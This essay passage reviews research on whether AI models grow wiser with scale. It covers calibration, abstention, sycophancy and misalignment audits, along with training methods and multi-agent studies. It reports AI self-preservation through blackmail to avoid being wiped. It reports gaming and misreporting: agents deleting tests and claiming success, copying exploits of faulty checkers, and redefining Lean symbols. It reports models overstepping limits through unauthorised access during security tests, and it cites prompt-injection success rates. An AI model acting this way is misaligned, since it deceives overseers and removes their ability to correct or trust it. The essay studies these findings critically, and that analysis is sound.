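Wisdom researchers rate knowing the limits of one's knowledge very highly, and it is also the component of wisdom that computer scientists have measured most. Computer scientists divide it into calibration and sensitivity. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. It is sensitive if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An adviser who is right 70% of the time and always says she is 70% sure is perfectly calibrated but not sensitive, so her confidence doesn't help her clients decide which advice to follow.

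Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that larger models tend to be better on both counts, citing studies from 2022 to 2024. They also give a figure for GPT-3.5, one of the older models. When one question it answered correctly and one it got wrong were chosen at random, it was more confident about the correct one 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

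*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), the latest survey of the subject, also finds, more cautiously, that larger models generally do better. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from commercial models whose size is secret. Little of it comes from models in between, and different studies used different tasks. The evidence suggests that performance rises with size, but it is far too limited to estimate how fast or to tell whether the gains level off.

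Some of the apparent progress may also reflect general ability. A model that finds a set of questions easy is often better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, simply because it understands the questions better. To correct for this, psychologists estimate how well someone with a given accuracy could tell right answers from wrong ones if they used all the information they had, then divide the person's actual performance by that estimate. A ratio of 1 means that no information was lost. The correction serves the same purpose as Ren's method. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cacioli in which ranking a group of models by this ratio exactly reversed their order under an uncorrected measure.

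By this measure, the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers seem to track its reliability better than the confidence it states. In one study of small models, researchers took confidence from those probabilities and found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. In another, models stated their confidence in words or numbers, and the ratios were about 0.62 to 0.92. The studies used different models, so the gap is only suggestive. In the second study, models asked for a number from 0 to 100 gave one of just three numbers more than three-quarters of the time. A scale from 0 to 20 improved their ratios, so fixing this defect might not require a larger model.

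Sha and colleagues, as described by Liu and colleagues, found that long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was best at judging its own answers. The tasks only involved manipulating digits, so these findings might not apply to giving advice. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task, but reasoning models were no better at this than other models, and familiarity with the task did not help.

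Confidence in an answer matters less when the right response is not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions such as those that rest on a false premise, leave out essential facts or have no known answer. Across 20 leading models, size made little difference to whether a model declined. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, where that training usually helps most.

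This is probably the best evidence against the scaling claim for any component of wisdom. The wife who complained to GPT-4 about her husband's bedtime rule had left out essential facts, and a wise adviser would have noticed. Rewarding a model for solving problems trains it to treat every problem as solvable. The problems in its training are, but many problems in marriages are not. However, the models dated from 2025 or earlier. The result is also evidence against a particular kind of training at least as much as against scale, and a developer could reward a model for declining to answer. Steyvers and Peters mention a similar effect in ordinary post-training, where human raters prefer answers that express no uncertainty.

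Newer models have improved at one kind of self-knowledge, explaining how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. In a study by Cash and Oppenheimer, reported by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 could do this about as well as people, but GPT-4o could not. thezvi interprets the loss figures as showing that pretraining changed little between those two models, so post-training probably accounts for most of the improvement.

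There is also some sign of a threshold. Advani found that asking a reasoning model to reflect on its work could do harm if the model had fewer than about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The small models found some of their mistakes but made new ones while correcting them. So models may need to reach a certain scale before reflection helps, much as psychologists think people need a certain amount of intelligence to be wise. The best models in use are almost certainly far past that point.

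### Other people's points of view

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested whether models can track what somebody else believes. In a typical story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and the model has to work out that she believes it contains chocolate. Kosinski wrote 40 such tasks and gave them to 11 models. The smaller and older models solved none. Versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

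This looks like an ability appearing from nowhere, but the scoring exaggerated the jump. To solve one task, a model had to answer 16 questions correctly, including questions about versions of the story in which the woman had looked inside the bag or the label was right. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then solves a task with probability

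$$p^{16}$$

A model that solved 20% of the tasks would need a p of about 0.90, and one that solved 75% would need about 0.98. On these assumptions, a gain of about 8 points on individual questions produces the 55-point gain on tasks. Kosinski had a good reason for the strict rule, because a model could get many single questions right by guessing, but the rule makes steady progress look like a sudden rise.

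The effect grows with the number of things that must go right. The table shows how often a model would get through a 20-reply conversation without a bad reply.

| Chance that a single reply is good | Chance that all 20 are good |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The pass–fail scores in the right-hand column, taken alone, might suggest that the ability to counsel people emerged between the second row and the fourth, while the left-hand column shows an ordinary improvement. Which column matters depends on the task. The left-hand column is a reasonable guide to most conversations, because a friend who says something tactless can apologise and carry on. For autonomous wisdom, the pass–fail score is often fairer, even though it makes progress look more abrupt, because an agent that permanently deletes a family's photographs cannot make up for it later.

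Some of the emergence that Pachocki describes may also work like this. He writes that OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, and that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. One false step invalidates a proof, so a slow fall in the error rate could produce a sudden rise in the number of correct proofs. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The figures give no more reason to expect good judgement than any other ability.

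Keeping track of a false belief is also only a small part of what psychologists mean by perspective-taking. GPT-4 solved three-quarters of Kosinski's tasks, yet a version of the same model scored zero for perspectives on the bedtime letter. It presumably could have described the husband's side if the wife had asked, but it didn't do so unprompted. Solomon's paradox is a similar gap in people, and it suggests that the ability to see another point of view and the habit of looking for one need separate tests.

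### Moral reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how models reason about moral problems in *MoReBench*. For 1,000 scenarios, experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria covering what a good answer should consider, how it should weigh the alternatives and what it should avoid. Neither scaling laws nor scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well models did. In terms of Ren's method, moral reasoning was more like the invented flattery test than the invented ethics quiz.

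This result counts against the intelligence-completeness thesis. If good moral reasoning were just general reasoning applied to moral subjects, the models best at mathematics should have scored near the top. The criteria reflect what one group of experts wanted an answer to include, so a large model might have scored lower for omitting a point it correctly judged unimportant, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result.

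In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a large collection of psychological questionnaires, reasoning problems and economic games, and found that larger models were more rational. This result sounds more favourable to scaling, and some of the tests, those on self-reflection, emotion regulation and open-minded thinking, resemble components of wisdom.

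But in those tests a model describes itself, and self-reports are a doubtful measure of wisdom even in people. A model can also learn from text which answers sound reflective. The scoring of the games raises a different problem. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Zhou and colleagues scored models by how closely they followed the strategy game theory recommends, which is to betray. They also counted keeping money back as rational in a game where players share the benefits of what they contribute.

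Sternberg would call a player who always followed that advice clever rather than wise, since his balance theory requires wisdom to serve a common good. Another part of the benchmark rewards cooperation in games where it benefits the player in the long run. An overall score adds the two together, so a model could become more "rational" by becoming more selfish with strangers and more cooperative with partners it will meet again, as we would expect of an agent that is intelligent but not wise.

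### Flattery and consistency

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared sycophancy in Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more often it repeated a user's opinion on questions with no agreed answer, and training the models to follow instructions increased this tendency. The models also agreed with a user who endorsed plainly wrong sums, although they got the same sums right when the user gave no opinion.

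We should expect a perfect predictor of text to echo a user's stated opinion, because people who announce an opinion usually go on to say things that agree with it. Scale made the models better at picking up this cue. The finding is from 2023 and concerns models that are now outdated, and some further training reduced the problem in the same paper. The finding still rules out the idea that scale alone always reduces sycophancy.

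An adviser's answers should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests this with 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if they answered it correctly every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions.

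A model that didn't know the answers to 3% of the questions would fail those every time and still score 97% under the stricter rule. A drop to 86% means that models often answer a question correctly once and then get it wrong in a slightly different form. Five independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would give about the same result, since 0.97⁵ is 0.86. The exam is weak evidence about judgement, though, because 73% of the errors came from misreading images. Inconsistency is also easier to detect in exam questions, which have clear answers, than in advice about whether a woman should leave her husband, where it would do more damage.

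### Conduct under one training recipe

The comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of scale concerns conduct. According to 机器之心, Kaplan published scores for four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. The scores, where lower is better, come from an automated audit designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or acting against their wishes.

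| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The score falls at every step, and the largest model's is 16% lower than the smallest one's. Kaplan suggests that a more capable pretrained model generalises better from alignment training, so it is more likely to grasp the general point after being told in a few hundred cases not to mislead people. He also thinks that the alternative, a small model with a lot of reinforcement learning, is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training will teach the model to pursue high scores.

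This is the best evidence that larger models get wiser under today's post-training, but it is limited, as Kaplan acknowledges. If size made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 24 chance of the four scores falling in this order. Four points are also too few to show whether the scores are approaching zero or 2.5. Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. Good conduct, as measured here, is only part of wisdom, since a timid system that did nothing unusual would also get a low score.

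According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another report on the article, Kaplan concedes that more capable pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where people could check it. A larger model might therefore behave better but be harder to supervise, and a person deciding whether to let it act alone would need to know about both.

Test awareness makes every comparison between generations harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that capable models are better at spotting artificial details, so a newer generation may recognize a test that seemed realistic to an older one. Test awareness does not always raise scores. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use,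 so the scores are still somewhat informative.

Newer models do not improve on everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is better than Opus 5 at coding, mathematics and long professional tasks. In long conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it did worse on requests about surveillance and covert influence campaigns. As an agent, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared, but it also helped most readily with legitimate security work. These mixed results suggest that good judgement is not a single quality that grows with a model's ability.

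### Why some models cheat so much more than others

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models from many developers. One of its tests measures how often an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates for five models.

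| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In Chang's example, the agent that deleted a project's tests and reported success was cheating in this sense. The spread is therefore directly relevant to whether anyone could trust such an agent to work alone.

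Greater capability could explain part of the drop in cheating. An agent that can do the task has less need to exploit a loophole, and Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. But a more capable agent is also better at finding loopholes, so if only capability had changed, cheating could just as easily have risen.

The ranking suggests that training, and not just capability, affects how often models cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and capability alone would be unlikely to group models so neatly by company. Within Anthropic, Fable 5.2 has the larger pretrained base and the better misalignment score, yet it cheated exactly as often as Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, though its capability score in Anthropic's figures was slightly lower (176.4, against 177.4 for Opus 5.5 and 179.4 for Fable 5.2). Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable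 settings, so these scores show only that the three models are close in capability.

The differences among the best-performing models are too small to support strong conclusions. The test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's could therefore come from a single scenario, but scores of 50.9% and 62.8% could not.

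Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* shows that models rank differently on a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google has the two best models on this test but the worst on the other. Developers seem to get the good conduct they work on, as we would expect if training explains more of the difference between models than capability does. A proper test would need small and large models from every company, all trained the same way, and the tracker was not designed for that.

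### Failures that persist

Chang's case against scaling relies partly on the persistence of failures such as sycophancy. Pretraining loss figures weaken this argument. OpenAI's models became far more capable from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but their pretraining loss barely changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss. Failures that persisted over this period did so despite a lot of new post-training, but they had not yet been tested against much better pretraining. If raters kept rewarding flattery throughout, we would expect sycophancy to persist, and its persistence shows little about what scale can do.

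The argument is stronger against the widest reading of the claim, which includes reinforcement learning. Developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning in those years, and *AbstentionBench* found that it made models less likely to say that a question had no answer. More of the same training is unlikely to fix the problem. Training with a different reward might, but it would not count as scaling.

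Some failures have not persisted. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has nearly eliminated one of them, at least in Gray Swan's tests. This is evidence against the view that such failures are built into the technology, but it supports the scaling claim only moderately, because two models of similar ability can differ so much in how often they cheat. The PaLM result and Kaplan's four scores are the only comparisons here in which model size changed and the training method stayed nearly the same. Larger models flattered people more in the PaLM result but behaved better in Kaplan's scores. The two measured different things, but training had also changed in the three years between them, and developers had begun to train directly against misconduct. A larger model may simply learn more thoroughly whatever its training teaches, which would make scale an advantage or a danger depending on the training.

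## Attempts to make models wiser by training, design and group work

If larger models mostly learn more thoroughly whatever their training teaches, developers who want wiser models could try to teach good judgement directly. Success would show that people can train some parts of wisdom into a machine, but not that scale alone supplies them. It would also fit the views of critics like Johnson and colleagues, who doubt that today's methods are enough but hope to see wise machines.

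### Teaching the reasons

One of the best-documented attempts began with tests in which models used blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas as agents. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in this test.

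Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this left the models with no lesson to apply when acting as agents, so they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave in stories, much of which came from science fiction in which AIs behave badly. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

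Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

| What the further training showed | Amount of text | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma avoiding the bad act | 30 million tokens | 15% |
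| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

Training a model on about ten thousand examples of an AI resisting temptation cut the rate at which it gave in by only a third. Examples in which the AI also explained why it was resisting worked far better. These explanations were part of the visible answer, so the model was learning to explain its behavior as well as to behave well.

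The last row is the most interesting for wisdom. In its training material, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks the AI what to do. A nurse might ask whether to exaggerate a patient's symptoms to get him a bed sooner. The AI only gives advice, and nobody threatens to wipe it. Yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma of its own. In one run after the training, it considered blackmailing Kyle, exposing the affair, questioning the timing and trying to save itself, but concluded that the company was entitled to shut it down.

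People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, which is known as Solomon's paradox. It is therefore surprising that lessons about other people's problems carried over to the model's own. One possible reason is that a language model has less self-interest to bias its judgment. Another is that "should I do this?" and "should she do this?" are very similar texts.

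Three million tokens of advice is very little compared with a pretraining dataset. Chinchilla, a small model by today's standards, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the advice would make up about two in every million. A lack of text is therefore unlikely to explain why the model had been misbehaving.

But the origin of the advice also gives defenders of scaling some support, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it. The model drafted the dilemmas and answers, then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misconduct rate after training was 19%, barely better than no training. So a model that sometimes blackmailed people could already write the advice that would stop it from doing so, once it had a good standard to follow. The understanding came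 from its earlier training, though people supplied the standard and decided to train the model on it.

### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach models the constitution itself. They had models write many documents about it in the style of ordinary pretraining text, along with fiction in which AIs behave well. In an experiment that measured only blackmail, training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate from 65% to 19%.

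Some of the stories were about AI characters in good psychological health, who set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The narration described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. Although these stories had nothing to do with blackmail, adding about 12,000 of them cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

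In these experiments, the models that remembered their constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, so they had probably learned more than how to recite it. But they answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Aristotle's complaint about young people who have the language of experience without the conviction seems to apply to these models, at least in part.

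### How far the training carries

Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved its test score but not its results on a broader automated audit of its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on the advice data improved both the test score and the audit results.

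The gains also survived reinforcement learning. The researchers trained four versions of a small model further by reinforcement, and the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead. However, the training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in the harder case, where a task accidentally rewards cheating. In a later project on correcting ten kinds of misconduct, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. There is therefore little evidence about what happens when developers keep adding reinforcement learning for capability after a model has learned to behave well, which is the situation that matters most for the widest reading of the scaling claim.

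Lindsey (2026), also writing from inside Anthropic, is less hopeful. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, since the obvious method also generalised poorly for Kutasov's team and the advice data was an exception. But Lindsey was writing almost seven months later, when Anthropic had been using the better methods for some time, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem.

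Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes four incidents from that year. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In the fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blames the incidents partly on its own operational security and partly on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

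Motivated reasoning is a failure of the metacognition that psychologists associate with wisdom. An agent told to break into a practice network might come across a real company's server and convince itself that the server is part of the exercise. Good principles don't help much if the agent can persuade itself that they don't apply. The blackmail test could easily miss this weakness, because the wrong act in that test is obvious.

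None of these tests measures wisdom as a whole. Refusing to blackmail Kyle takes only ordinary decency, and a model could pass every test here and still give a grieving widow poor advice. The experiments do bear on Chang's claim that wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". The researchers did have to install something, but it was a small amount of text that led the model to apply what it already understood. It is unclear whether the method works better or worse on larger models. Kaplan thinks that larger models generalise better from alignment training, but Kutasov's team worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence about scale.

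### Rewarding the strategy as well as the answer

Johnson and colleagues want developers to train metacognition more directly. In one proposal, a model first learns to choose the right strategy, such as recognising when a case calls for humility, and then learns to carry it out. In another, the model states its strategy along with its answer and earns a reward only if both are right.

An invented example shows what the second proposal would add. Suppose 40% of the letters to an adviser leave out an essential fact. A model gives the right advice 90% of the time when it has all the facts and 50% of the time, by luck, when it lacks one. Asking a question always produces the missing fact. The table gives the average reward, counting a success as 1.

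| Model | Reward for a right answer | Reward only if strategy and answer are both right |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Always asks | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Asks only when a fact is missing | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If training rewards only the answer, a model that never asks questions still scores 0.20 from lucky guesses. That reward also can't distinguish a model that asks only when necessary from one that always asks, even when the user has already explained everything. The joint reward distinguishes all three. It would also discourage attempts to answer unanswerable questions, which *AbstentionBench* found in models trained to reason.

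However, someone has to decide which letters lack an essential fact. Johnson and colleagues suggest judging a model against what a wise person would do, or by whether its explanation is acceptable. Experts could probably agree about a letter that never says how old the children are, but they would find it harder to agree that a wife's account of her husband is too one-sided to act on.

A stated strategy may also differ from the one the model used. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up plausible explanations for their answers, and the problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer who rewards humble explanations might get a model that decides at once and then writes a humble one. Lindsey's team is trying to inspect activity inside the network, which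 could eventually show whether the model had considered that it might be wrong.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that human metacognition is mostly a product of evolution and that experience mainly teaches people particular strategies. If current models lack the right built-in structure, more training might not help, just as listening to speech will not teach a squirrel to talk. They point out that a language model produces one token at a time, and that information does not flow back from its later layers to its earlier ones as it produces each token. But they acknowledge that models do some planning, for instance when they write rhymes. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can also reread it before answering, which is a kind of feedback. The squirrel comparison therefore looks too pessimistic, although better feedback has not reliably made models better judges of their own answers.

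### Designs for machine metacognition

In case training is not enough, Johnson and colleagues list six changes to the design of AI systems, which they call speculative.

| Design | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | The system stops when its confidence falls below a set level, then tries again or seeks an outside check |
| Source ratings | The system rates how reliable each source is and lowers the rating when the source leads it into error |
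| Layered control | One part of the system chooses strategies for the others, and a separate auditor looks for inconsistencies |
| Thinking aloud | The system describes its own reasoning so that people can check it |
| Social checking | Several AIs must agree, or an answer must survive questioning by independently trained debaters |
| Offline review | The system stops acting for a while, compares different ways it could have reasoned and corrects its confidence |

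Chang's coding agent deleted a project's tests and reported success. A checkpoint would have stopped it only if its confidence had dropped, and it may have been confident throughout. The auditor in the layered design, which is close to Chang's own proposal of a governing layer, might have detected that the "clean" repository no longer had a way to check whether the code worked. But the auditor would need to understand why tests matter, so the design moves the judgement to another part of the system without explaining where it comes from.

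Source ratings and offline review both require feedback on when the system was wrong. A weather forecaster gets that feedback the next day, but a system that advised a couple to stay together may never get it, and might keep rating its worst sources highly.

Johnson and colleagues question the usual aim of giving AI the right values, since people disagree about values and have changed their minds a great deal even in recent history. They would rather give AI good ways of handling disagreement. One strategy is for AI to lean towards doing nothing when an action would be harmful under any of several conflicting norms, while learning what those norms are and avoiding overconfidence. Cheung and colleagues found that language models already lean towards doing nothing more than people do. It would be harder to teach them when to act, since doing nothing may also cause harm, for example when a woman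 keeps quiet about her friend's violent boyfriend.

Strategies also probably cannot replace values altogether, since a con man can be humble about what he knows and attentive to his victim's perspective. Johnson's team reports that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, but this may be due to their upbringing, which a model has not had.

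### Contemplative prompts

Other researchers have borrowed from traditions that aim to make people wise. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) take four principles from Buddhism. Mindfulness is continuous awareness of one's own mental processes and the consequences of one's actions. Emptiness is the recognition that goals, beliefs and values are approximate and depend on context. Non-duality loosens the boundary between self and other, and boundless care extends concern to every being.

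They tested the idea on GPT-4o by adding instructions to its prompts, without changing the model. They used 100 requests from AILuminate, a standard set of prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of a model. They compared six kinds of contemplative instruction with a baseline of the same request with nothing added. Four of the six were based on the principles, one asked the model to relax its prior assumptions, and one combined the principles. Another language model scored each answer for safety on seven criteria.

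Most of the instructions produced significantly higher scores than the baseline, and the combined version did especially well on requests about self-harm, sexual exploitation and hate speech. These results are encouraging, but the baseline was weak, and almost any instruction to stop and think about the consequences might have raised the scores. To show that the Buddhist content mattered, the researchers would have needed to compare these instructions with equally long ones from another source, such as a hospital's ethics code. Declining to help with a hateful request is also a small part of wisdom, and developers already train models to do it.

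Still, an instruction cannot give a model much new knowledge. If the gain is real, GPT-4o could already give safer answers but usually didn't. Self-distancing, or thinking about one's own problem in the third person, has a similar effect on people. In both cases, the reasoner seems to need a reminder more than new knowledge, and an autonomous agent would have to remind itself.

Laukkonen and colleagues therefore propose building the principles in more deeply, by designing them into the system's structure, writing them into a "wisdom charter" that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers, or rewarding reasoning steps that display them. They admit that a model could comply with a charter superficially while missing its point. Rewarding contemplative reasoning carries the same risk, since a model could learn to write calm, compassionate sentences without changing what it does.

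Emptiness offers one answer to Chang's complaint that intelligence does not question its goals, because an agent that regards every goal as provisional has less reason to defend one at all costs. But the agent might also hold good values less firmly, and set aside its concern for others under pressure if it treats that concern as a context-dependent approximation. Boundless care is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only if the agent does not treat care as provisional too.

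The paper also repeats a suggestion by Doctor and colleagues that care drives intelligence, because an agent that tries to relieve more kinds of suffering has to understand more of the world. On that basis it says that scaling intelligence and scaling compassion become synonymous. But that would require greater intelligence to produce more care, and the suggestion supports only the reverse. For example, a physician doesn't come to care about more patients by learning more medicine.

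### Aiming at a good life

Most alignment work tries to stop models from doing harm. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare this in *Positive Alignment* (2026) with psychology when it studied only mental illness. A model can follow every safety rule and still be of little use to someone trying to live well. They want developers to aim also for human and ecological flourishing, including health, meaning, character and close relationships. A model with this aim might also need fewer separate corrections, since trying to help people grow gives it a reason not to flatter them.

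This research programme has not yet produced a result. Its aim is closer than harmlessness to what psychologists mean by wisdom, but it adds the risk that a system promoting the good life will impose somebody's idea of it. Laukkonen and colleagues respond that people and communities should choose what the system promotes. For example, a man might tell his chatbot that he wants to make peace with his brother, and authorise it to remind him of this when he asks for help with an angry message. Laukkonen and colleagues also want many legitimate bodies to share oversight, so that no single company decides what flourishing is.

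Letting people choose their AI protects them from paternalism, but many would presumably choose the flattering AI that participants preferred in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The proposal works best for people who already know they want correction. The brother also has no say in which chatbot the man uses.

### When agents work together

If wisdom is partly social, developers might make models wiser by having them work together. The social checking in Johnson's list depends on such interaction. Group work could also help for a mathematical reason. A majority of many independent advisers can be right far more often than any one of them, although agents that read one another's work are not independent.

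*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents had programming tasks with a faulty automatic test that a program could pass without doing what the task required. According to Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026), the agents were instructed not to exploit the fault and were allowed to report it instead.

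In one team experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated themselves. Newsroom America reports that 4% cheated when their shared record held only honest work. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied it when it was marked as accepted, and most copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In a separate experiment, 34% of the agents still cheated when an AI reviewer rejected the cheats.

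Agents also applied the lesson to new work. Vaid gave agents a fresh problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Kutasov's team had found that advice about one kind of dilemma improved conduct in another. Here, a single bad example generalised in much the same way.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These two rates are enough for a rough calculation of what can happen to a group. Suppose each agent sees the work of k others chosen at random, and c is the share of agents that cheated in the last round. The chance that an agent sees at least one cheat is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, so the share that cheats in the next round is

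$$c' = 0.02 + 0.42\,[1-(1-c)^k]$$

The table shows where the share settles if nobody cheats at the start.

| Colleagues whose work each agent sees | Share of agents that end up cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 8 | 44% |

The agents are the same in every row. A developer who tested them one at a time would find that 2% cheat, but would not know how a well-connected team of them would behave. Real networks are more complicated. Newsroom America reports that in Vaid's network, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after the researcher planted a first case, and that warnings from honest agents limited the spread.

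Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, while other models were much more susceptible to copying. Copying is therefore probably not inevitable when agents work in groups, though an agent that spots the fault still has to decide what to do about it.

If agents copied honest mistakes as readily as they copied cheats, group work could remove the benefit of having many agents. In the earlier example of 101 independent advisers, the majority was right about 84% of the time. If one adviser answered first and almost all the others copied the answer, the majority would be right about 55% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Johnson's team recommends using debaters with different training, who should share fewer mistakes from the start. Having them answer before they read one another's answers would also help.

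### Agents that object

A Google DeepMind study had more mixed results. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how researchers had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, work on 71 mathematical problems in Lean. The researchers gave the agents a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs, and told them not to cheat.

One agent found that it could make a hard problem trivial by redefining mathematical symbols in its submission. Lean accepted the result because the trivial statement was true, and the rest of the checking system did not establish whether it was the one the researchers had meant. Accepted proofs went straight into the library, where other agents studied the trick and used it to compete for the remaining problems. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the cheating began within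 an hour.

Then some agents began to object without being told to. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, staged boycotts, filed complaints and proposed ways to repair the system. Their warnings spread through the same messages as the trick.

All 100 agents ran on the same model, so a difference in the model's wisdom cannot explain why some cheated and others protested. The difference must have come from chance and from their circumstances, perhaps which messages they had read or how hard their problems were. People's wisdom also varies from one situation to another, but here the same system behaved well and badly at the same time. It makes little sense to call Gemini 3.1 Pro wise or unwise on this evidence, and it would be more useful to ask which arrangements lead agents to object.

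Research on human groups suggests some answers. The DeepMind agents competed for a shrinking supply of problems, much as Grossmann's trainees competed until he began giving credit for help and criticism. In Staudinger and Baltes's experiment, conversation helped only when people had time to think alone afterwards. Agents that adopt a trick as soon as they see it in the library skip that step, and developers could test whether a pause would help.

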